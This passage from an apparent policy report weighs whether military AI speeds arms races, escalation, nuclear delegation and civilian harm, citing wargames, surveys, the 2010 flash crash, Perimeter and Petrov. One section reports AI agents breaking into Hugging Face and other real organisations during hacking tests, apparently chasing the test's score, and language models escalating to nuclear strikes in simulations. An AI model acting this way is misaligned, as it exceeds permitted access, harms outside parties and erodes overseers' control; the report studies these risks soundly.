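However, a military can move slowly through most of a project and still rush the part that keeps people safe. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment but went into production before its first test flight. Replicator's timetable had the same weakness, because a fixed date for thousands of weapons rewards delivery whether or not the software can recognise a target.

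Commanders have their own reasons to resist delegation. They want weapons they can trust and forces that obey them, and they are held responsible for what goes wrong. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a statement that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, wrote in March 2026: humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the game, a commander bears more of c than a minister does, because the machine may kill the commander's own soldiers.

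That is a real restraint, and probably the best one without a treaty. But Cooper was fighting a much weaker air force, so his words are weak evidence of what a commander would accept if he were losing, his links were jammed, and his enemy no longer waited for human approval. Project Agincourt's leaders have also promised that the new systems won't be declared ready until combatant commanders can use them in combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. But that requirement tests whether a weapon works, and a weapon can work very well without a person approving its targets.

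### The money and the drones

American defence spending has risen sharply since Scharre applied Wallace's test. According to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the total defence budget rose from $862 billion in 2025 to $1,009 billion in 2026, or 17 percent before inflation. The administration requested $1,450 billion for 2027, a further increase of 44 percent. Even after inflation, both figures are above Wallace's threshold of 10 percent.

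AI explains only part of that. The request includes $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $58.5 billion for AI and command networks, together just under 8 percent of the total. The first sum covers drones that people fly by hand, and $46 billion of the second is for computing infrastructure. Still, this share is far above the older figure of 0.7 percent, which is out of date for 2026.

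Congress is unlikely to provide all the money requested. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative depends on a separate bill that Republicans would have to pass without Democratic votes, and that Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. By late November the bill had little chance of passing, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Funding would still grow very quickly under the Senate appropriators' proposal for the ordinary budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that they offered $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. This includes an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, which is 13 times what the group received in 2026.

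Deliveries are improving too. By late November the Army had supplied nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that soldiers release from aircraft or vehicles, to 11 divisions and three other formations. Defense Daily reports that it was on schedule. The Army expects to receive hundreds of thousands of other small drones by 2027. Most of these drones, though, may need a person to fly them or mark the target.

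There are no comparable public figures for China or Russia, so Wallace's test, which needs evidence from both sides of a race, remains incomplete. China's swarm of 200 drones is known from state television. The evidence on Russia comes mostly from wreckage in Ukraine and suggests that Russian engineers were responding more to Ukrainian jamming than to American spending. Work's scenario, in which one side drops human approval because the other side's machines decide faster, has no confirmed example outside close defence against missiles and drones.

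"Arms race" describes American spending on drones better now than it did in 2021, but nobody can show that rivals are racing to delegate decisions to machines. That distinction may not reassure China's planners. They can read a request for $54 billion and a doctrine that foresees completely autonomous systems, and they could respond to both even if Congress later rejects the money.

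## Would faster machine decisions make war more likely or less?

Machines could make war more likely by answering each other's attacks before anyone can intervene. They could also make it less likely by replacing soldiers whose deaths a government would feel bound to avenge. Both arguments can be right because a weapon may decide quickly, have nobody on board, or both. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds good reasoning on each side and too little evidence to settle the question. Most of the existing evidence concerns drones that people fly remotely.

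### Twenty responses in two minutes

Suppose two navies let software return fire in a disputed strait, and a faulty sensor causes a patrol boat to launch one missile. If each side's software responds with 1.2 times the force it just received, the twentieth response is about 38 times as strong as the first shot. At six seconds per response, this takes two minutes. If each side instead responds with 0.9 times the force, the twentieth response is only about an eighth as strong as the first shot, and the fighting dies down.

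A fight grows if each response is larger than the one before. Speed determines how many responses occur before a person can stop them. If officers took six minutes to approve each response, an admiral who needed two minutes to reach a telephone could stop the fight before the first reply. If software responded every three seconds, 40 responses would fit into those two minutes, and if each were 20% larger than the last, the force would grow nearly 1,500 times. No navy has that many missiles within range, so a real fight would end sooner, when one side ran out of weapons or targets.

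A fight can grow even if neither side wants it to. Each side might try to match the other's attack exactly but overestimate the damage it suffered by 20 percent, so it hits back too hard. Restraint by one side can be enough to stop this. If one navy answers each attack with 1.2 times as much force and the other with 0.8 times as much, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 0.96, so the fight slowly shrinks. But the restrained navy takes more fire than it returns, and its commanders may not accept that.

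Purely defensive weapons don't create a loop of automatic retaliation. When a Phalanx gun destroys an incoming missile, the attacker has no new strike to respond to. Such a loop requires weapons that are allowed to fire back at whoever attacked, and there is no confirmed case of two states' weapons fighting each other this way.

### The flash crash of 2010

People who worry about such loops usually point to the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators traced the fall to one firm that was trying to protect an investment by selling E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Drum (2010) puts the sale at $4 billion.

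Between 2:41 and 2:44 in the afternoon, the selling drove the contracts' price down about 3 percent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Automated traders then began buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other, so trading was heavy but real demand was low. At 2:45:28 trading in the contracts stopped for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

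The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls trading algorithms the primary drivers of the crash, while press accounts of the official report put more weight on the single large sale. The two explanations are compatible, because one firm decided to sell and trading programs, each working as designed, made the resulting fall in prices much larger.

Scharre asked in an interview with 80,000 Hours whether armed forces could suffer a "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to control. After the stock market's "flash crash" in May 2010, regulators required exchanges to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. An article from CNAS (2018) points out that battlefields have no such circuit breakers.

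The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes circuit breakers, software that would automatically restrict AI-driven operations once the fighting passed a set intensity. In the loop above, a breaker set at five times the force of the first shot would trip on the ninth response, after 54 seconds. But a financial exchange can stop all its traders at once, and nobody can do that to two armies. If only one navy installs a breaker, it will stop shooting while its enemy can continue, and an enemy who learns the threshold can plan around it.

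The analogy also fails because weapons have to travel. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers only 1.8 kilometres in six seconds and needs more than five minutes to cover 100. Forces can therefore do real damage to each other at that pace only if they are already close together, such as ships in a strait. Distance gives less protection than this suggests, because software can respond as soon as it detects a launch. Cyberattacks aren't limited by travel time in this way, and Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI there, according to Rodriguez's summary.

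Exchanges cancelled thousands of the flash crash's most absurd trades, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. The crash is good evidence that fast programs can together cause an outcome that none of their owners wanted, but it can't show how often armies would give their weapons the same freedom.

### RAND's game of thinking machines

A RAND wargame published in 2020 tested whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions, its lead author, Yuna Wong, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, everyone had autonomous systems, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in East Asia.

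The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, gives a move-by-move account of the game. After an American cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier and a large US-Japanese exercise, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point. When the blockade failed, China tried to stop all Japanese civilian ships from leaving port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines.

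Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. The sinking caused the first deaths in the game, which Wong said "really raised the temperature". China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing casualties, and the fleets withdrew. When the game ended, the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. It also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially attempts to calm a crisis. Players changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve, presumably because a commander who has handed over control can't easily back down. But when the Japanese and American players set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, the Chinese players only watched.

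The foundation's account supports the finding about signals better than the one about speed. The lone destroyer would have been just as puzzling if it had taken a week to arrive, and people chose to sink the submarine after several rounds of provocation. China may have regarded its attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk, but those attacks led step by step to a crewed target. This was only one game, and neither country had yet deployed such machines on a large scale, so somebody had to imagine how they would behave.

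### Fear of losing quickly

In "When Speed Kills", Horowitz argued that speed can add to the danger before anyone fires. The work considers two features of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In remarks reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that a country that fights at machine speed may win a war faster but may also lose one faster.

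A government that could lose within hours has a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if it would prefer peace. Suppose two rivals have 100 missile launchers each, and a surprise attack would destroy 60. Whoever attacks first would have 100 launchers against 40. A government that receives a doubtful warning may not dare to spend an hour checking it. If the launchers were so well hidden that a surprise attack would destroy only 10, the government could check the warning and still have 90 launchers even if the warning proved true.

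But software can also give leaders more time. If a missile takes ten minutes to reach its target, leaders have nine minutes to decide if a program detects the launch after one minute, but only six if an analyst takes four minutes to detect it. Horowitz makes this point about warning of nuclear attack, and it applies to ordinary missiles too. He adds that armed forces want weapons that work, and that leaders dislike giving up control over how far a conflict goes.

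Horowitz thinks both arguments may hold at different times in a technology's life. At first, people tend to trust a new system more than its performance justifies, and they stop looking for its errors. After some failures, they may trust it less than they should. If he is right, an autonomous weapon would be most likely to start an unwanted fight in its early years, when its operators have seen few of its mistakes.

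### Sending machines instead of soldiers

Leaders may also be more willing to use force when fewer of their soldiers are at risk. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Drones are also cheaper, though this probably matters less. A crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs $17 million, while a similarly capable Predator drone costs just over $4 million. Some scholars also think cheap drones help states reopen conflicts that had been frozen for years.

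Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones make leaders more willing to start a confrontation. In *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk about his book of the same name, he calls this a moral hazard, meaning that leaders take more risks because they are shielded from the consequences. He therefore expects conflicts to be more frequent but generally less intense.

Drones could lead to more wars or fewer, depending on how much they increase the number of armed confrontations and how much they reduce the chance that each one becomes a war. Suppose two rivals have ten armed confrontations a decade and one in ten becomes a war, for an average of one war a decade. If drones double the confrontations to 20 but only one in 25 becomes a war, the average falls to 0.8. If one in 15 does, it rises to about 1.3. Nobody has measured these rates for any pair of rivals.

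Drones may also prevent some confrontations. According to one theory that Lin-Greenberg reviews, an army under constant watch can't secretly prepare an attack, so its neighbour has time to reinforce the border and deter the attack.

### What officers did after losing a drone

To test whether drones limit escalation, Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell in a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and the US ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. The scenarios differed only in whether the aircraft had a crew. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died.

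None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three teams with the crewed plane did. If three teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they had, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed plane. So the result is probably not luck, despite the small number of teams.

The teams' discussions help explain this result. The drone teams joked about the loss, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." A colonel on a team that had lost the crew said "The gloves are off." But most of the talk in both groups was about practical matters, such as how to prevent the next attack without starting a war. One drone team still threatened to strike if there was another attack, and planned to have fighter jets escort later drone flights, which would put pilots back at risk.

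Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar case. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued.

These experiments tested only the first response, with no opposing team to retaliate, and the players were soldiers rather than the politicians who would decide. Lin-Greenberg expects a state to react more strongly if it keeps losing drones. He also reports that players in another of his wargames were more willing to shoot down a drone if they thought its owner wouldn't retaliate.

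Two shootdowns in 2015 fit the same pattern. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy Global Hawk drone. Tension was already high because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombing. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The World (2022) concludes that because the aircraft was a drone, the incident didn't start a wider war.

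Trump's explanation is unusually direct evidence, but he may have had other reasons to avoid a war. A crew's deaths also don't always lead to strikes. In 1969 North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans, and the United States assembled a large force but didn't attack.

In all these cases, people decided how to respond. The cases are good evidence that governments retaliate less when they lose only a machine, but we can't infer from them what would happen if a machine chose the response.

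### Machines that can wait

One argument for letting machines decide is that software doesn't panic or seek revenge, as people sometimes do. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or undertrained soldiers make fatal mistakes, and Lin-Greenberg cites experiments in which anger made people take greater risks to avenge a wrong.

An uncrewed weapon can also hold its fire when threatened. If an unknown vessel speeds toward a patrol boat at night, a crew of 20 has to choose between shooting at what may be fishermen and risking an attack that could kill the whole crew. An uncrewed boat can let the vessel come close enough to identify it, or absorb the first shot, and its owner risks losing only the boat.

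The boat will wait only if its commander has set it to. A commander may prefer it to shoot first if boats are scarce, if it carries secret equipment, or if the enemy's boats fire sooner. A boat can't both wait and fire first, so competition over speed undermines much of this advantage.

The absence of emotion has drawbacks too. Fear can make people attack too soon, but it can also make them back down. Johnson, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, argues that replacing human empathy and intuition in strategic decisions would be fundamentally destabilising. Some language models escalated to nuclear strikes in simulated crises even though they had no anger and no lives to lose.

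### Agents that exceeded their limits

A patient machine is useful only if it follows its orders. In 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their agents, language models that carry out long tasks with computer tools, had acted on real systems without permission. OpenAI reported that a large group of its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills in July. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

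These cases have little bearing on a weapon such as Harpy, which can hit the wrong radar but cannot enter a computer network. They are much more relevant to agents that armed forces might use in cyber operations. Such an agent would have a broad goal and many ways to pursue it, and a military cyber unit would ask it to hack, as the testers did. That request makes the tests poor evidence of how an agent would behave while drafting a supply plan.

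In a crisis, the delay in identifying the attacker may be more worrying than the break-in itself. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a state's agents did the same to a rival's air-defence network, the state might spend a week honestly denying an attack that its own agents had made. The rival would probably suspect that the state was preparing an air raid, and would be hard to persuade that the agents had only been trying to raise a score. Written instructions are a weak safeguard against this, so armed forces would do better to limit which networks an agent can physically reach.

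### When each case holds

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND's researchers judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are in physical danger on the battlefield, and most likely when machines decide and mostly people are in danger. The other two cells in the table are inferences from the evidence above.

| | Mostly machines in danger | Mostly people in danger |
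|---|---|---|
| **People decide on retaliation** | Least likely to escalate, though leaders may start more confrontations | Deaths create pressure to retaliate, but leaders have time to resist it |
| **Machines decide on retaliation** | Losses are cheap, but a loop can grow until it reaches people | Most likely to escalate |

Machines are therefore likely to calm a crisis if they replace crews on dangerous patrols and a person still has to approve any retaliation. Calm is more likely if neither side could win by striking first and if drone losses are rare enough for governments to ignore. Automatic defences are also likely to have a calming effect, as long as they shoot only at incoming weapons and identify them correctly.

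The danger grows when both sides let machines hit back, their forces are close together or linked by computer networks, and each answers with more force than it received. It also grows if neither side can tell a malfunction from an attack. To help with this, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement. States that joined would share information about the systems they deploy. This could keep an accident from leading to a war over the following days, but it couldn't interrupt a two-minute exchange, so states would also have to forbid their weapons to return fire without approval.

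The safest arrangement, in which people make the decisions and most of the forces sent are machines, carries a military disadvantage. In RAND's game, the United States and Japan used it and lost the initiative to China, which relied more on AI for its decisions. It is also hard to keep people out of danger when crewed and uncrewed forces operate together. A navy that wants drones to reduce the risk of escalation would have to keep its crewed ships well away from them, because a fight between two uncrewed boats can spread to a destroyer with 300 sailors a few kilometres away.

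## Will any state let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons?

There is no public evidence that any state lets a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control. Their promises are short, hard to enforce, and cover different steps in the use of nuclear weapons. A state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack would still have reasons to automate retaliation, and the Soviet Union partly automated its own during the Cold War.

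### What the nuclear powers have promised

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary made the same point, Dawn reported. The American readout doesn't define human control or specify which steps are part of the decision.

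American law has contained a similar principle since December 2024. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the rule requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The section doesn't cover how the president reaches that decision.

The table gives the most recent statement by each of the seven states in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026. NPT stands for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

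| State | Statement | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NPT report, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions |
| Britain | Joint paper with the US and France, 2022; the 2024 "Blueprint for Action" on military AI | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| France | The same two texts; NPT report, 2026 | The same |
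| Russia | NPT report, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | Human control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use |

Only Israel and North Korea have made no such statement. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it can't easily promise how it would control them. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't make clear whether a machine or officers with standing orders would carry out the strike.

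China's wording has become vaguer. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that the white paper returned to a broad phrase China had used in 2021, without naming nuclear weapons. This leaves China more room to interpret the Lima statement but doesn't withdraw it.

American law may become stricter. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senate Democrats blocked the whole bill in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In late November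 the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text, Defense Daily reported, so the ban was not yet law.

### Why a state might automate anyway

A missile fired from a submarine could reach a capital within minutes, and software that quickly assessed a warning of attack would leave a president more of that time to decide. As warning times shrink, states therefore have reason to automate the assessment well before they have reason to automate the launch. An automatic launch would save a state's missiles from being destroyed only if a person would have no time to decide.

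Fear of a strike on the leaders is a better reason to automate the launch itself. An attacker that can kill everyone with the authority to retaliate, or cut their communications, may hope to escape retaliation. The American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own automated system for this reason. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, reject the idea but expect the temptation to grow if AI speeds up conventional war so much that governments fear a rapid defeat. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that even states without nuclear weapons could use AI-enabled conventional weapons to attack nuclear command networks.

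A state can also make retaliation more certain by delegating it to people. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. A country with submarines hidden at sea gains little from an automatic launch, while one with a few missiles on land and a ruler who distrusts his generals would gain more.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe in *Delegating Destruction*. Once someone activated it, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the Soviet leadership. If there was none, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

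On this account, the machine gave a person the authority to launch, and that person decided whether to use it. He could refuse, which a fully automatic system would not allow. But he would have been cut off from Moscow, and most of what he knew about the attack would have come from the same sensors the machine had relied on to give him that authority, so he would have had little independent evidence for deciding whether to refuse.

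How much choice the official had is disputed, and popular accounts often describe a doomsday machine that needed no human. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the system may still be active in some form. The commander of Russia's missile forces told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it was on duty, but outsiders can't check this or find out whether engineers have since changed the official's role.

Perimeter may have made a nuclear war started by mistake less likely. Leaders who trust that someone will retaliate after their deaths can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is true, instead of launching before the missiles land. That benefit depends on the system not triggering retaliation when there has been no attack, and nobody can test it under the conditions of a real attack.

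### Are automatic threats more believable?

Perimeter was built to retaliate, but Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation could also help an aggressor. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the threat of retaliation won't deter the computer.

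They tested this in three survey experiments, first reported in Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against his troops. The threat was an ordinary one in one version, while in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO attack. The table shows the effects of the automatic threat.

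| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No reliable difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No reliable difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No reliable difference |

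Participants in the first experiment were told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment omitted that statement, which may be why the effect on support for defying Putin became too small to distinguish from chance.

The politicians were more willing to back down from the automatic threat, even though they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates, or that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Each politician read both versions, so some may also have answered the second by comparing it with the first.

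All three experiments skip the aggressor's hardest step, which is proving that the threat is real. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed it, including that the automatic system was switched on. A real Putin would have to prove this without revealing the code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. He would also have strong reason to keep a hidden override, and NATO would know that. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that states might bluff. Their results are fair evidence that a proven automatic threat would have some extra force, but they don't show that anyone could prove one.

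### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack to his superiors, who might have ordered retaliation. Light reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm, according to a Lawfare podcast.

Real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over ten million days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. A machine that launched at every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake after about three years, on average.

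Petrov said in later interviews that he doubted the alarm because the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds. He also knew that the system was new and didn't trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The computer's count was correct by its own criteria, but it didn't compare that count with the number of missiles an American attack would probably begin with.

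A better system could use much of this. Suppose half of all false alarms show five missiles or fewer, but only one real attack in 100 would begin that way. Among alarms that small, there would be about one real attack for every 5,000 false alarms. Ground radar would help even more. Suppose it also detects 99 percent of attacks and raises false alarms on one day in 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the satellite's false alarms. Both systems would then raise an alarm in 98 of the 100 attacks and on only about ten peaceful days, so nine out of ten double alarms would be real. But waiting for confirmation takes time, because ground radar detects a missile minutes later than a satellite does. Ground radar would also help less if one AI model interpreted both signals, since it could misread both in the same way.

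No sensor can measure how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the daily chance of an attack during a crisis were 1 in 1,000, the original satellite alarm would be real about half the time. Somebody has to estimate that chance, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is no data on fighting nuclear wars for a system to learn from. It also warns that opponents could manipulate the data the system receives. A rule to ignore five missiles would have given the right answer in 1983, but an enemy who learned of the rule could start a war by firing five missiles at Moscow.

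Another officer in Petrov's place might have passed the alarm on, so his success doesn't show that people can be relied on. An undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* reported evidence of automation bias among survey participants who were put in a position like his with an AI adviser. The participants weren't trained officers, but an officer who has seen the adviser be right for years may find it harder to overrule.

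### A person with the final word

Most nuclear powers seem unlikely to make launch fully automatic, because leaders guard their authority over nuclear weapons and most of these states have other ways to make retaliation likely. North Korea is the hardest case to judge. AI seems much more likely to shape the warning, the assessment and the list of options while a person makes the final decision. Supporters say such systems can find threats in noisy data faster than people can and help a president make a nearly impossible choice.

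States have probably begun giving machines tasks peripheral to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman surveyed official, technical and press reports and found AI in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, where it supports decision-making and situational awareness. Many of her American examples are further from a launch order, such as maintaining B-52 bombers and managing the nuclear stockpile. Her sources don't establish that AI advises any leader on whether to launch.

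A government could keep a promise that only humans will decide to use nuclear weapons and still let machines shape the decision. Suppose a president with five minutes left sees a screen showing a 91 percent chance of attack and three options. The estimate might assume that two sensors are independent when the same software interprets both. It would also change with a different assumption about the risk of war, and he has no time to check either assumption. The options might come from a language model of the kind that readily escalated in simulated crises. If he picks the first option, the government has still kept its promise, because a human made the decision.

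The American, British and French pledges come closest to covering this case, because they include the actions that inform a decision. But they require only that a person be involved at that stage, and an officer who forwards the machine's estimate meets that requirement. The Lima statement and India's pledge cover only decisions. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed limits on AI tools in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. NTI (2025), an American nuclear security group, reports concern among its advisers that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient".

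The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for military officials to report regularly on their use of such tools, with independent audits. It might be easier to adopt a narrower rule that at least one source of warning must reach the leader without passing through the AI system that interprets the others. A state could follow that rule without waiting for its rivals, since it gains nothing by retaliating for an attack that never happened.

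## Would machine targeting kill fewer civilians or more?

Machine targeting could make each strike more accurate and still kill more civilians in total, because it also lets an army strike far more often. The ethical debate has mostly been about accuracy. Much of it is a response to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who argued that machines could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers.

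### Arkin's case for the machine

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin compares machines with how soldiers actually behave in combat rather than with a perfect standard, so a robot that sometimes kills the wrong person could still be an improvement.

He first argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target. An uncrewed patrol boat, for example, can let an unknown vessel approach. The argument applies less well to the one-way attack drones that armies now buy in huge numbers. Such a drone's battery runs down as it waits, so a commander who doesn't want to waste the drone has a reason to let it attack on weaker evidence.

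Machines also feel no fear or anger, and Arkin thinks they can avoid the human habit of forcing new information to fit existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner. But anger explains only some killings of civilians. Arkin's lists of causes also include punishing a population and pressure from above for a high body count. Those are often commanders' aims, and a machine would carry them out without objecting.

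Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people, including radar that works through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster. That may come true for a warship, but the Russian drones that Ukraine recovered in Zaporizhzhia relied on cameras and a cheap computer.

Robots working beside soldiers could record what everyone does and report violations, and Arkin thinks their presence alone might improve behaviour. The records would help only if somebody outside the unit received them. A one-way drone destroys its record when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the record first, which jamming may prevent.

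Several of these benefits don't require a machine to choose the target. A person flying an armed drone from a bunker also doesn't have to shoot in self-defence, can use the same sensors, and leaves the same recording. So in 2026 an autonomous weapon should often be compared with a remote pilot who has good software, and that pilot is harder to improve on than the frightened soldier in Arkin's argument.

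### What soldiers told the Army

Arkin cited an anonymous survey of 1,320 American soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006 to support his low opinion of human conduct. About 10 percent reported mistreating non-combatants. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent of those surveyed would have treated all of them as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment.

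The survey supports a narrower conclusion than Arkin's. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, explains that "mistreatment" meant stealing, damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone. The 10 percent figure therefore measures neither the rate of unlawful killing nor how often soldiers mistook a civilian for a fighter. Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops with hostile thoughts hadn't acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with one in ten reporting that they had mistreated someone.

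Training may also improve soldiers' conduct more easily than Arkin's argument suggests. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied a brigade in Iraq whose leaders taught a session of 60 to 90 minutes using clips from war films such as *Platoon*. The share of soldiers who reported damaging property unnecessarily was 13.6 percent of 397 before the training and 5.0 percent of 421 about three months later. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 percent.

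The training study had no untrained comparison group, so a quieter period of the war could explain part of the change. Soldiers may also be more inclined to give the right answer just after learning it. Still, the study is evidence that soldiers' conduct can change. Heller (2025) defends autonomous weapons in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* and argues that biases in human judgement are almost impossible to remove in combat. He may be right about mistaken identity, which the study didn't measure.

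### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype "ethical governor" to show how a robot might obey the law. The governor, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, is a second program that checks every attack the robot's main software proposes.

The governor first checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. It then blocks any attack that would break a listed prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. The robot also holds its fire unless at least one rule of engagement requires the attack. If the attack passes both checks, the program tries different weapons and release points to find the combination that does the least damage to civilians.

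In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the strike.

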